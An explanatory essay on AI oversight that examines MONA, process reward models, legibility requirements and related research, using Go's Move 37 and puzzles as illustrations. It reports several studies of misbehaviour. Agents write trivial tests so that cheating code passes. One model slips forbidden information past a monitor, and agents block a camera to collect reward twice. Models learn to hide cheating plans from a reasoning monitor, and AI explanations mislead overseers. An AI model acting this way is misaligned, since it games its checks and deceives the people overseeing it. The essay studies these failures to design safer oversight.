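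Another remedy is to wait before judging. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, trained a PRM to read the steps that come after the one it is judging. With those later steps, the PRM put the first error in the wrong place in 15.7% of cases, down from 37.6% without them. They attribute this largely to the PRM no longer mistaking useful detours for errors. Their PRM also raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points in a greedy search with eight candidates. But the model has to finish writing each candidate solution before the PRM can judge its next step. An overseer who must approve a real action before it happens can't wait for the later steps.

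## Can an overseer who looks ahead approve setbacks?

An overseer who must judge an action before seeing its later effects can still try to predict them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) train an agent to take the step an overseer expects to be most useful, and what happens afterwards never changes the score.

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) optimizes only one step ahead and relies on the overseer for foresight. An overseer who sees why a setback will help later can approve it, but MONA excludes plans whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. Researchers disagree about how many good plans that would rule out.

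### From ordinary training to MONA

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, collects rewards and learns which actions lead to the highest total. In state s, it learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards,

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and the later rewards may be discounted. An early step gets credit for whatever follows it. The agent can therefore discover by trial and error that a setback pays off, even if no overseer understands why.

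Ordinary training can discover reward hacks in the same way. These are ways of earning a high reward that the designer wouldn't want. Some take several steps, such as covering a sensor and later doing something it would have detected. Ordinary training gives the first step credit for the later gain, and the overseer may see nothing wrong with either step.

Myopic training keeps only the first term, r(s, a). The agent then has no reason to prepare a trick, but it also has no reason to accept a temporary loss. MONA restores the foresight by adding the overseer's approval:

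r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. In practice, the overseer can give one score that covers both.

In the software rewrite, suppose the agent gets one point for each test it repairs, loses one for each test it breaks, and gets 100 for delivering the feature. If it patches the old module, no tests break and it has a 0.5 chance of delivering the feature. If it replaces the module, 40 tests fail at once. Finishing the conversion would bring 140 points, 40 for the repaired tests and 100 for the feature. A hopeful overseer puts the probability that the agent will finish at 0.8, and a sceptical one puts it at 0.3.

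| Step | Immediate reward | Hopeful overseer's approval | Total | Sceptical overseer's approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the old module | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Replace the module | −40 | 112 | 72 | 42 | 2 |

Without approval, the agent learns to patch, because patching scores 0 and replacing the module scores −40. The hopeful overseer's approval outweighs that loss, so the agent learns to replace the module. With the sceptical overseer, it learns to patch, and it will keep patching even if the sceptic is wrong. Even if the agent tries the replacement during training and it works, that success adds nothing to the score of the step that made it possible.

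A detour also needs approval more than once. After the replacement, the overseer has to prefer each part of the conversion to putting the old module back. If the sceptic takes over halfway, the agent may learn to undo the work.

In theory, this kind of foresight can be enough. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal plan if approval equals the optimal value function of the next state. This is the one-step test that V\* makes possible, so every necessary setback passes. A second theorem covers imperfect overseers. Suppose approval equals the total reward that an expert would collect by taking over after the agent's next step. The agent then picks the step that gives the expert the best start. If it does this at every step, it earns at least as much, on average, as the expert would earn alone, so an agent trained with MONA can do better than its overseer. Both theorems assume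 exact forecasts and measure success by the specified reward, which may itself be wrong.

### Why the overseer can't wait for the results

The overseer's job would be easier if it let the agent finish and then approved the steps that worked, because it would no longer have to guess whether the conversion would succeed. But the overseer would also give a high score to a step that set up a successful trick, and the agent would learn the trick just as it does in ordinary training.

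Farquhar and colleagues explain that under ordinary training an agent gains by influencing every later state and reward, while under MONA it gains only by influencing the present state, reward and approval. It still has a reason to make a step look better than it is, but no reason to set up a trick for later. In a simulated loan office, ordinary training taught a language model to slip forbidden information past a monitor. MONA did not, but the behaviour returned under MONA when approval was based on having a frozen model finish the task.

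Farquhar and colleagues rank six methods of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The methods differ in how much they depend on results.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Setbacks that can earn approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Those the overseer could turn into success | Excludes plans that only the agent could complete |
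| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Those whose benefit the overseer can see | The overseer may misjudge the agent |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Those whose benefit the predictor can see | The predictor may foresee that a trick will pay without saying that it is a trick |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | Those the overseer does turn into success | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
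| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Those that work in the simulator | Most of the protection disappears |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | Those that work | The method becomes ordinary training |

The first two rows differ in who is expected to continue the work, which also determined the value of the half-converted program. An overseer who couldn't finish the conversion would reject the replacement under the first rule but might accept it under the second. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second rule to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing it and carrying it out. Rules further down the table require less foresight from the overseer to approve a good setback, but they also let more tricks through.

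### An agent that writes its own tests

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solve short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for each problem. A second copy of the model scored each test on whether the input was valid and the expected output correct, but not on whether the tests covered the whole problem. The first copy then wrote the program. It was rewarded mainly for the share of its own tests that the program passed, and it lost 0.002 points for every character of code.

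The researchers trained one group of agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA, using the same rewards and ten random seeds for each. The only difference was that ordinary training passed the reward for the program back to the test-writing step. The test scores served as MONA's approval, although they were a poor forecast because they ignored coverage.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were cheating. When asked for a program that sorts a list, one of them wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both the input and the expected output. Every test was valid and correct, and its program passed them all by returning the input unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command also saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points. Later in training, the agents settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same answer.

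The MONA agent simply sorted the list. Agents trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on tests the researchers had held back. These agents had also tried writing easy tests during training, but easy tests earned no more than demanding ones at the first step, so training didn't reinforce the trick.

Demanding tests make the next step harder, so they are a sacrifice for the ordinary agent. MONA doesn't count that later loss against the agent. One-step training therefore discourages setbacks that lower the score immediately, but it doesn't discourage ones that appear a step later unless the overseer predicts them. The overseer here never rewarded coverage, so the variety in the MONA agents' tests probably came from what the model already tended to do.

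The experiment was artificial in one respect. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to be a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. They believe this subtly affected what the agents tried and learned. MONA also didn't rule out a simpler cheat, in which an agent used the second step to write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Some agents did this, but the penalty for long programs meant it brought no net benefit.

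### Noisy forecasts and longer horizons

Another experiment used a much simpler agent over as many as 50 steps. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes, and its task is to push one of them into a hole in the corner. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 for every step. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice.

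Farquhar and colleagues computed a perfect overseer for this world. They corrected the reward to give 1 point for the first box and take 1 away for the second, found the best policy under that reward, and used the policy's value function as approval. An agent that used this approval and looked one step ahead did what the designers wanted. With longer horizons, agents increasingly learned to block the camera.

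Some good moves in such a world look like setbacks. An agent standing between a box and the hole has to walk away from the hole to get behind the box. An overseer who scored distance to the hole would penalize that move, but the value function gives it a better score because fewer moves remain. The researchers didn't report on such moves separately.

The researchers also added random errors to the approval. Some of these errors had a standard deviation as large as 0.9, while a move in the right direction raises the value the overseer is judging by only about 0.01. Agents with a short horizon failed the task more often as the approval got noisier. A longer horizon helped because the agent could see the actual reward for pushing in a box. The researchers found a horizon at which agents usually did the task without cheating, even with very noisy approval.

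A poor forecast isn't always better than none. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it cheated less than with very noisy approval, presumably because some of the random errors favoured the trick.

An agent with a longer horizon can also accept a setback without relying on the overseer's foresight. In the single stack of blocks, the four moves change the number of goals met by −1, 0, +1 and +1. An agent that adds up the first three changes gets 0 and has no reason to start. An agent that adds up all four gets 1, so it takes B off the stack without anyone's approval. However, looking four steps ahead can also let the agent discover tricks that take four steps.

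Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a version of the grid in which blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes. The more boxes the trick required, the longer the horizon could be before agents learned it. A designer could therefore safely allow useful detours if they were all shorter than the shortest trick, but in real work nobody knows how long the shortest trick is. Looking further ahead also doesn't always earn more reward. In one problem the researchers constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91, because the path that is better over two steps turns out badly at the third.

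Finally, they started some agents with a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained them out of it in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. This shows that MONA removes the incentive to cheat, rather than just making agents less likely to discover the trick.

### When the overseer has to be learned

Real overseers have no perfect value function, so they need an approximate one. Heath (2026) tried building one for the same grid in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the cheat. Approval was the first probability minus the second.

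| Training | Intended behaviour | Cheating | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with ideal approval | 99.9% | 0% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 11.9% | 0% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they don't count as an independent replication. The third row is Heath's own result. The fall from 99.9% to 11.9% is hard to attribute to the imperfect overseer, because the agent also had roughly one six-hundredth of the training and Heath ran most settings only once. The absence of cheating is equally hard to interpret because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or a dishonest one.

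His classifiers also needed examples of cheating, which means that someone had already recognised the trick. MONA is supposed to work when nobody can.

### What the overseer doesn't know

In both grid experiments and in the programming task, the overseer understood the task from the start. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes discusses projects where the AI comes to know much more than the overseer. He asks readers to imagine an employee who believes that whenever they press Send, the world will end, and their boss will then judge the email without sending it. The employee cares only about how the email looks, not whether it helps the project. If the boss can't tell a useful email from a useless one that looks just as sensible, the employee has no incentive to write the useful one.

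Byrnes first objects that the overseer lacks the context the AI has built up. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but the overseer has to know that it is better than a thousand or a million similar proposals. To find out, she may have to repeat much of the project herself. If she doesn't, he expects the project to go worse than if she had done all the work alone.

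This seems to contradict the theorem that MONA does at least as well as an expert, but the theorem assumes that approval is exactly right about the project as it stands, including everything the AI has already worked out and stored. Byrnes doubts that a person who looks in on one step could give such approval.

He also thinks AIs trained this way will be bad at deciding what they need to find out. In his example, an AI designing a laser sensor proposes buying a $225 safety standard because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The overseer can't tell whether the AI really is unsure. She can't rely on what it says, because training rewards whatever explanation gets the best score. She can ask whether she would be unsure herself, but she and the AI may know different things. So she ends up approving the research that looks useful to her.

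Gathering information is a common kind of setback. It uses time and money without advancing the work. It helps only by improving later decisions, and how much it helps depends on what the agent didn't know before.

Byrnes's third objection is that the overseer will reject good steps when she can't follow the reasons for them. His example is Move 37, a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. He accepts that thorough audits with AI assistance would reduce this problem, but doesn't think they would remove it. He also says that this kind of oversight might not hurt the performance of present systems, and might even improve it, because they aren't yet very good at working things out for themselves.

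### How the designers answer

Byrnes wrote his criticism before MONA had its name. When he later asked whether MONA was the idea he had criticised, Shah, the paper's senior author, confirmed that it was. Farquhar and colleagues accept part of his case. They say that MONA will earn less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and that Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. But they think MONA could produce agents with strongly superhuman abilities, and they suggest several ways to help the overseer see further ahead.

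The simplest way to help an overseer approve a setback is to let the agent explain its plan. In *MONA*, a blog post that shares the paper's short title, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah expect that an agent could come up with a strategy no human had thought of and then explain why it would work. The overseer who sees 40 failing tests might approve the replacement once the agent explains which tests they are and how it will repair them.

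However, explanations also give the agent a new way to mislead the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that allowing them makes hacks within a single step more likely. Byrnes expects training to make explanations more elaborate and turn them into manipulation, including false claims wherever the overseer can't check. He considers this much less dangerous than an AI that learns to seize power. It is still a serious problem for setbacks, because the overseer has to take more on trust when the benefits are further away.

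*Debate* training may help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports on language models that learn from the verdicts of a judge model. In ordinary training, rewards rose while accuracy fell, so the models were learning to fool the judge. When two models argued against each other before the judge, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed higher. The paper didn't test MONA, but a debater could give MONA's overseer a reason to doubt a bad explanation or to accept a good setback. A commenter on the blog post proposed combining the two methods, and gave the example of a debater pointing out that a step is wrong but still brings the agent closer to the answer.

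A second answer is to put more effort into the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues suggest prediction markets, tournaments and whole research projects, since overseers can take far longer to give approval during training than would be practical once the system is in use. This could overcome a lack of context, but it has the drawback that Byrnes describes, because an overseer who needs a research project to answer the question about the bolts is already close to designing the aeroplane.

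Another option is to judge larger steps. In the discussion under Farquhar and colleagues' post, Shah recommends this for agents that operate a computer. The overseer could approve a step of perhaps 100 actions instead of each click. A short detour would then begin and end within one step, so the overseer wouldn't see it as a setback, but the overseer could also miss a short trick.

Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each step. This loosens the rule against observing outcomes, but he thinks it is mostly safe because the overseer sees only the next state. In his example, an agent is booking a restaurant table, and the overseer, who isn't paying attention, approves a click on "Menu". She then sees the wrong page, approves going back, and approves a click on "Book". The agent wastes two clicks but still makes the booking.

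In that example, the overseer approves a detour after an accidental wrong turn. A deliberate setback is different because its immediate result is bad. Right after the agent replaces the storage module, the overseer sees 40 failing tests and none of the benefits. Unless she already understands the plan, this could make her less willing to approve the replacement.

The authors' last answer is that MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems, so nobody has to accept its drawbacks yet. They recommend better monitoring first. In early 2025, Shah wrote that there wasn't much serious reward hacking, let alone hacking over several steps. The authors think the tradeoff becomes worthwhile once AI systems are so capable that people can no longer detect their tricks. Byrnes thinks the drawbacks could be prohibitive for those same systems. The experiments can't settle this, because none of them tests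 an agent that knows something the overseer needs to know but doesn't.

### Does short-sighted training make anything safer?

In a 2020 essay that Farquhar and colleagues cite, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training gives up a great deal for unclear benefits. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the overseer can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, but in myopic training she has to decide immediately whether the email was a good idea. To train AlphaGo, its developers only had to specify what counts as winning. Ngo thinks the work would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of every move.

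Ngo also argued that short-sighted training doesn't produce short-sighted thinking. For any approval score M(s, a), he constructs a reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M available in the next state).

An ordinary agent values an action at its reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. With this R, the subtracted term cancels the value of the next action, leaving M(s, a). The far-sighted agent trained on R and the short-sighted agent trained on M therefore have the same best policy, so planning ahead helps both or neither. For example, an agent that wants to know whether the overseer will approve the new storage module benefits from working out where the rewrite will lead.

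Shah accepted this point at the time, and MONA says that it can't guarantee an agent free of long-term schemes. The agent might choose a step now that commits it to a course later. MONA claims only that the training doesn't reward the agent for doing so. Ngo's point is good news for plans that include setbacks, since an agent that can think ahead can propose a detour and explain it even though it is trained to optimize only one step at a time.

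Ngo's argument about manipulation is harder to answer. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda that will sway its readers. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If she predicts it in enough detail to be swayed, she will approve the first paragraph for the wrong reason. Ngo doubts a vaguer prediction would be good enough for demanding work. For example, an overseer of a rocket project might have to foresee, months in advance, why the rocket needs a particular bolt.

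Shah replies that a small mistake in a reward can make a disastrous plan score best, while a small mistake in approval usually leads to a poor step, and the overseer would have to approve many such steps before they did great harm. He mentions a program that learned to drive a racing boat in circles because doing so scored points. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling. He also expects overseers to use AI assistance, so that the overseer and the assistant together know more than the agent they are training.

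Shah thought his main disagreement with Ngo was over whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences, and Ngo broadly agreed that this was where they differed. Many setbacks can seemingly be judged only by their expected consequences. An overseer can approve a polite email because it follows good practice, but taking apart something that works is usually justified only by what comes later. MONA's safety advantage may therefore be smallest for the plans that most need an overseer with foresight.

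Ngo also considered a compromise in which the overseer watches the whole attempt and then rates each step separately. This would let her recognise a setback that later proved useful, but he conceded that it would make manipulation easier again. Farquhar and colleagues rule it out for that reason.

### Language-model agents in 2026

MONA's tests on language models had only two steps, because the researchers had trouble getting ordinary reinforcement learning to work over longer tasks. They have since moved on to other projects. Some later research on training language-model agents is relevant to the choice between short and long horizons.

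*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) studies conversations in which a model scores each reply. Earlier work found that agents trained on the score of the next reply do well in that turn but make the conversation as a whole worse, as expected when training is short-sighted and the score doesn't look far enough ahead. But training over whole conversations didn't prevent hacking. The scores kept rising while performance on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined. The agents used some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once. MONA would not have stopped these tricks, because each one fits into a single reply.

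Other researchers give the overseer more information about results. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), a teacher model judges each action after seeing how the environment responded to it. If the response comes immediately, this is close to the exception that Shah would allow. *UniOPSD* (2026) combines judgements made in hindsight with the final outcome of the task. Sometimes one credits an action that the other penalises, and the method adjusts how much weight each receives. An agent trained this way can learn from a setback that no overseer predicted, but its training lacks the separation from outcomes on which MONA's protection depends.

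## What is lost when steps must make sense to the person checking them?

A legibility test rejects any step the overseer can't follow. Byrnes uses the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, the best-known step that expert observers couldn't follow. The experts misread it, but it is hard to say what AlphaGo would have lost if they could have vetoed it.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge.

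Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move was an error, according to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), a look back by the head of Google DeepMind. One commentator double-checked his screens for a mistake, Google Arts & Culture recounts. AlphaGo rated the move as good but also as one no human would play, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

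AlphaGo could rate a move as very unlike human play but still promising because it estimated how human a move looked separately from how good its prospects were. Google DeepMind describes one neural network that selects moves, trained at first on expert games, and another that predicts the winner.

Like AlphaGo's move 37, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, by Google's estimate, and it led to his only win. A veto on any move with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance would have blocked both. But some of AlphaGo's strange moves were bad. Late in the fourth game, when it calculated that it was behind, it played several that lost points, according to the British Go Association. An overseer who had learned from move 37 to trust strange moves would have approved those too.

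Accounts differ on how much Move 37 mattered. Hassabis calls it decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) disagrees, citing expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after the move. It also notes that he seemed to stumble at the end because he was short of time. Lee himself never felt that he was leading, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). The same article reports that AlphaGo rated its chances highly from the middle of the game, while the professionals couldn't tell who was ahead. Their commentary is therefore weak evidence about the effect of any one move.

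KataGo, a later Go program, provides a more independent evaluation of Move 37. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. That suggests the move was good, but how much a veto hurts depends on the alternatives. If Move 37 gave AlphaGo a 0.56 chance of winning and the best move the experts would have accepted gave it 0.55, AlphaGo would lose one more game in a hundred on average because of the veto, a difference too small to detect from a single game.

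Move 37 was hard to understand, but it wasn't clearly a setback. Move 167 of the same game looked more like one, because it seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators called it a blatant mistake. AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not its margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. An overseer who measured progress by the lead in points would mark down moves that gave up points to make the win safer.

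Go also has an exact final result, so DeepMind could train AlphaGo's forecasts on millions of finished games, and anyone who doubted the move could wait to see who won. If the move had been a blunder, AlphaGo would have lost a game. The owners of the program with the new storage module have no such record of finished rewrites to learn from, and they could lose their data if the rewrite goes wrong.

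### Two travellers who have to go back

Psychologists in the 1970s studied a simpler case of a good step that looks bad, a puzzle in which three hobbits and three orcs have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. The boat cannot cross empty, and the orcs must never outnumber the hobbits on either bank, or the orcs will kill them.

The shortest solution takes 11 crossings. The number of travellers on the far bank after each crossing is 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 6, so it falls five times. Four of the falls are by one, because somebody has to bring the boat back. At the sixth crossing, one hobbit and one orc must both return, and the number drops from 4 to 2.

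Knowles and Delaney (2005), in *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost*, gave a computer version of the puzzle to American students and largely reproduced the earlier results. Students visited two positions significantly more often than the rest and tried more illegal moves there. One is the position before the sixth crossing, where Knowles and Delaney note that the right move seems more like backtracking than advancing.

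The retreat may not be the only reason for the difficulty, because three illegal moves are also possible in that position. Both legal moves send two travellers back, but one undoes the previous crossing and the other leads to the solution, so counting travellers doesn't distinguish them. In the other hard position, which doesn't require an unusual retreat, the right move takes two orcs forward. It looks like a dead end to anyone who hasn't noticed that one of them can bring the boat back.

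*A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems* (Jeffries, Polson and colleagues, 1977) presents a model of how people choose moves, which reproduced their moves in four versions of the puzzle. The model combines means-ends heuristics, which favour moves that seem to bring the goal closer, with assumptions about memory and about how people detect illegal moves. Its success is consistent with the idea that people prefer moves that look like progress, although the other parts of the model also contribute to that success.

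The misleading position slowed people down but seldom stopped them. In Knowles and Delaney's first experiment, 64 of 70 students solved the puzzle within 20 minutes. They could move back and forth until they tried the right move. A veto on any drop of two would have made the puzzle impossible to solve. An overseer who checked only when the boat was back on the near bank, and again at the end, would have seen the count go 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, without ever falling.

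Knowles and Delaney also tested a penalty for letting the orcs outnumber the hobbits. Students facing the penalty had to rate ten words for pleasantness after each such move before they could continue. In the second experiment, these students solved the puzzle twice, with the penalty in force only the first time. They made an average of 2.35 illegal moves per solution, compared with 6.48 for students who never faced a penalty. Punishing invalid steps therefore made people more careful, without significantly changing the number of legal moves they made. Knowles and Delaney didn't test a penalty for going backwards.

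These students chose their own moves, which is harder than judging a move that comes with a plan. Someone who sees all 11 crossings written out can check in a minute that the sixth is necessary.

### Does human feedback already look ahead?

A person who scores an agent's steps may already take the future into account, as three lines of research suggest people often do in simple tasks. If so, a setback that helps later could earn a good score immediately.

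In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had people train a simulated dog. The trainers praised the same behaviour more if the dog had previously been doing worse. The researchers concluded that people's feedback resembles the advantage, the change in prospects that Setlur and colleagues use to score lines of mathematics. Under such a score, taking B off the stack of blocks deserves praise if the agent would otherwise have left it there. The praise should fade once the agent makes the move routinely, so it is a mistake for a program to treat each score as a fixed reward.

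In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied how people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour. They proposed that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one in which the agent's decisions are closer to the best available. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. In a simple delivery game, regret predicted people's choices better than reward did.

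In the single stack of blocks, where each move loses a point, suppose one clip shows the agent taking B off the stack and another shows it wasting a turn. Both clips lose a point, so a person who only adds up rewards has no preference. But the first clip leaves three moves to go and the second leaves four. The first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 1, so a person who judges by regret prefers the first clip, even though it shows a setback.

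In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues found that teachers used praise to signal which behaviour they wanted. The teachers often praised a learner for returning to the right path without having punished it enough for leaving. A learner that adds up its rewards can then get the highest total by leaving and returning again and again, like the bicycle that rode in circles. The praise made sense as a message about each step, but maximising it could lead the learner away from the behaviour the teachers wanted.

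In all these tasks, the people giving feedback knew how to reach the goal, so their scores reflected which steps would help later. The commentators who saw Move 37 were experts, but they would have lacked the foresight to score it that way.

### What readable reasoning costs

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) also measured what language models give up when their work has to be readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, they trained a strong model to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could check. The strong model, called the prover, earned reward in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the weaker model, the verifier, and in a "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did so. The verifier then learned from both kinds of solution, and the game repeated.

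Over several rounds of training, people with little time to read became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only for correct answers, it became more accurate, but people made nearly twice as many errors in judging its work as they had before. Training for legibility produced only about half as much gain in accuracy as training for correctness alone. That is a large loss, although the models are now old and the problems were easy. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the loss came from avoiding detours, which grade-school problems rarely need.

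A milder demand can do much less harm to performance. When DeepSeek trained R1, the model tended to mix languages as it reasoned. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this slightly reduced performance. Using one language makes the reasoning easier to read and still lets the model try an approach and abandon it.

Penalising reasoning that looks bad is riskier. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to read the reasoning of another as it learned to write code. The monitor was good at spotting plans to cheat on the tests. When training also penalised the coding model for reasoning that revealed such plans, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it, so the overseer lost a warning sign.

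For this reason, Baker and colleagues recommend leaving the reasoning free of such pressure, even if the model is less useful as a result. Detours are then worth keeping in the record. A tidy argument is easier to check for validity, but a record that includes abandoned attempts gives the overseer more evidence of what the model was trying to do.

Developers can sometimes make a model's reasoning more readable by using more computing time. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that models which reason at greater length are generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can give answers as good as those of a larger model that reasons briefly, and its overseer can see more of what it is doing, though the answers take more computation to produce.

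### Doing what the observer expects, or explaining

Planning researchers have a formal way to weigh these losses. An agent and its observer each have a model of the task, which covers the possible actions, their effects and their costs. A plan is explicable if it is close to what the observer would expect from their own model. If the agent's best plan is not explicable, the agent can choose a plan closer to what the observer expects, or it can correct the observer's model until the best plan makes sense. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues call this correction "model reconciliation" in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017).

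One example is a robot that has to tuck in its arm before it can drive. A person who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, so the tucking looks like a wasted step. The robot looks for the smallest set of facts that would make the person see its plan as the best one, such as the fact that it can't drive with its arm out, so it doesn't need to describe its whole design.

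In the software rewrite, suppose that writing the new storage module and converting the program takes 10 hours in any case. Replacing the old module all at once adds 3 hours, because colleagues can't use the program while the tests fail. Running both modules side by side avoids that disruption but requires keeping their data consistent, which the reviewer thinks takes 1 hour and the agent knows takes 9.

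The reviewer therefore expects the agent to run both modules, estimating that this will take 11 hours and the replacement 13. Running both modules actually takes 19 hours, and the estimate for the replacement is correct.

| What the agent does | Hours of work | Hours of explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs both modules, as the reviewer expects | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Replaces the module after a short explanation | 13 | 1 | 14 |
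| Replaces the module after a long explanation | 13 | 8 | 21 |

Explaining saves 5 hours if the agent can persuade the reviewer in one hour, and nothing if persuading her takes 6. She will also think the replacement is faster once she believes that keeping the data consistent takes more than 3 hours, so the agent doesn't have to convince her that it takes the full 9.

The agent's explanation might also fail. If explaining takes an hour and would save six hours if it succeeded, trying saves time on average when the chance of success is above one in six. Requiring steps to make sense to the checker therefore sacrifices little when the plan the checker expects is nearly as good or the better plan is quick to explain, and a lot when neither is true.

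In *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati let an agent mix the two approaches. It chooses a plan and an explanation together, to minimise

length of the explanation + α × how much worse the plan looks to the observer than the plan she would expect after hearing it.

The weight α sets how much it matters that the plan still looks odd to the observer. The agent says little and leaves the observer puzzled when α is low, but as α rises it explains more or chooses a plan that needs less explaining.

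The method works only if we know what the observer believes and can state in a few facts how that differs from what the system believes. The example of the robot's arm meets both conditions. Move 37 probably doesn't, because AlphaGo's reasons for it came from a search through many continuations and a network trained on millions of positions. A commentator could be told the estimated chance of winning, but would have to take it on trust.

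An explanation can also convince the observer without being true. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019) that an agent can search for false changes to the observer's model as easily as for true ones. In the rewrite, an agent that preferred the replacement for some other reason could claim the 9 hours even if the figure were false. The reviewer would have to test the claim, and the time that takes should count as part of the effort of explaining. MONA's overseers face the same problem when they let an agent argue for its own steps.

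### Proofs that a machine checks

In mathematics, a program can now check proofs. Lean, the most widely used language for such proofs, checks only whether each step is valid, so a step can pass without bringing the proof closer to its goal and without anyone understanding it.

Good proofs often contain steps that seem to make the problem harder. Suppose the goal is to show that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² is always less than 2. The natural method is induction, which assumes the claim for n terms and derives it for n + 1. It fails here because knowing that the sum is below 2 doesn't guarantee enough room for the next term. Induction does work for a stronger claim, that the sum is at most 2 − 1/n. The extra 1/n leaves enough room, since 1/(n+1)² is less than 1/n − 1/(n+1). An overseer who wanted each step to make the remaining task look easier might reject the switch to a stronger claim, whereas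 the proof assistant Lean would accept it because Lean checks only that the proof is valid.

AI systems made heavy use of this freedom in 2026. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom Math, describes how dozens of AI agents produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the work exposed errors in it, most of them minor. Few people could follow every step of either version, but people no longer have to do so to know that the theorem is true. They still have to read the formal statement and its definitions, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would also pass the computer's check.

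People can also try to understand a result after accepting it. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long a certain logic problem takes to solve, with a machine-checked proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Requiring the first proof to make sense to its readers would have delayed the result that prompted the simpler ones.

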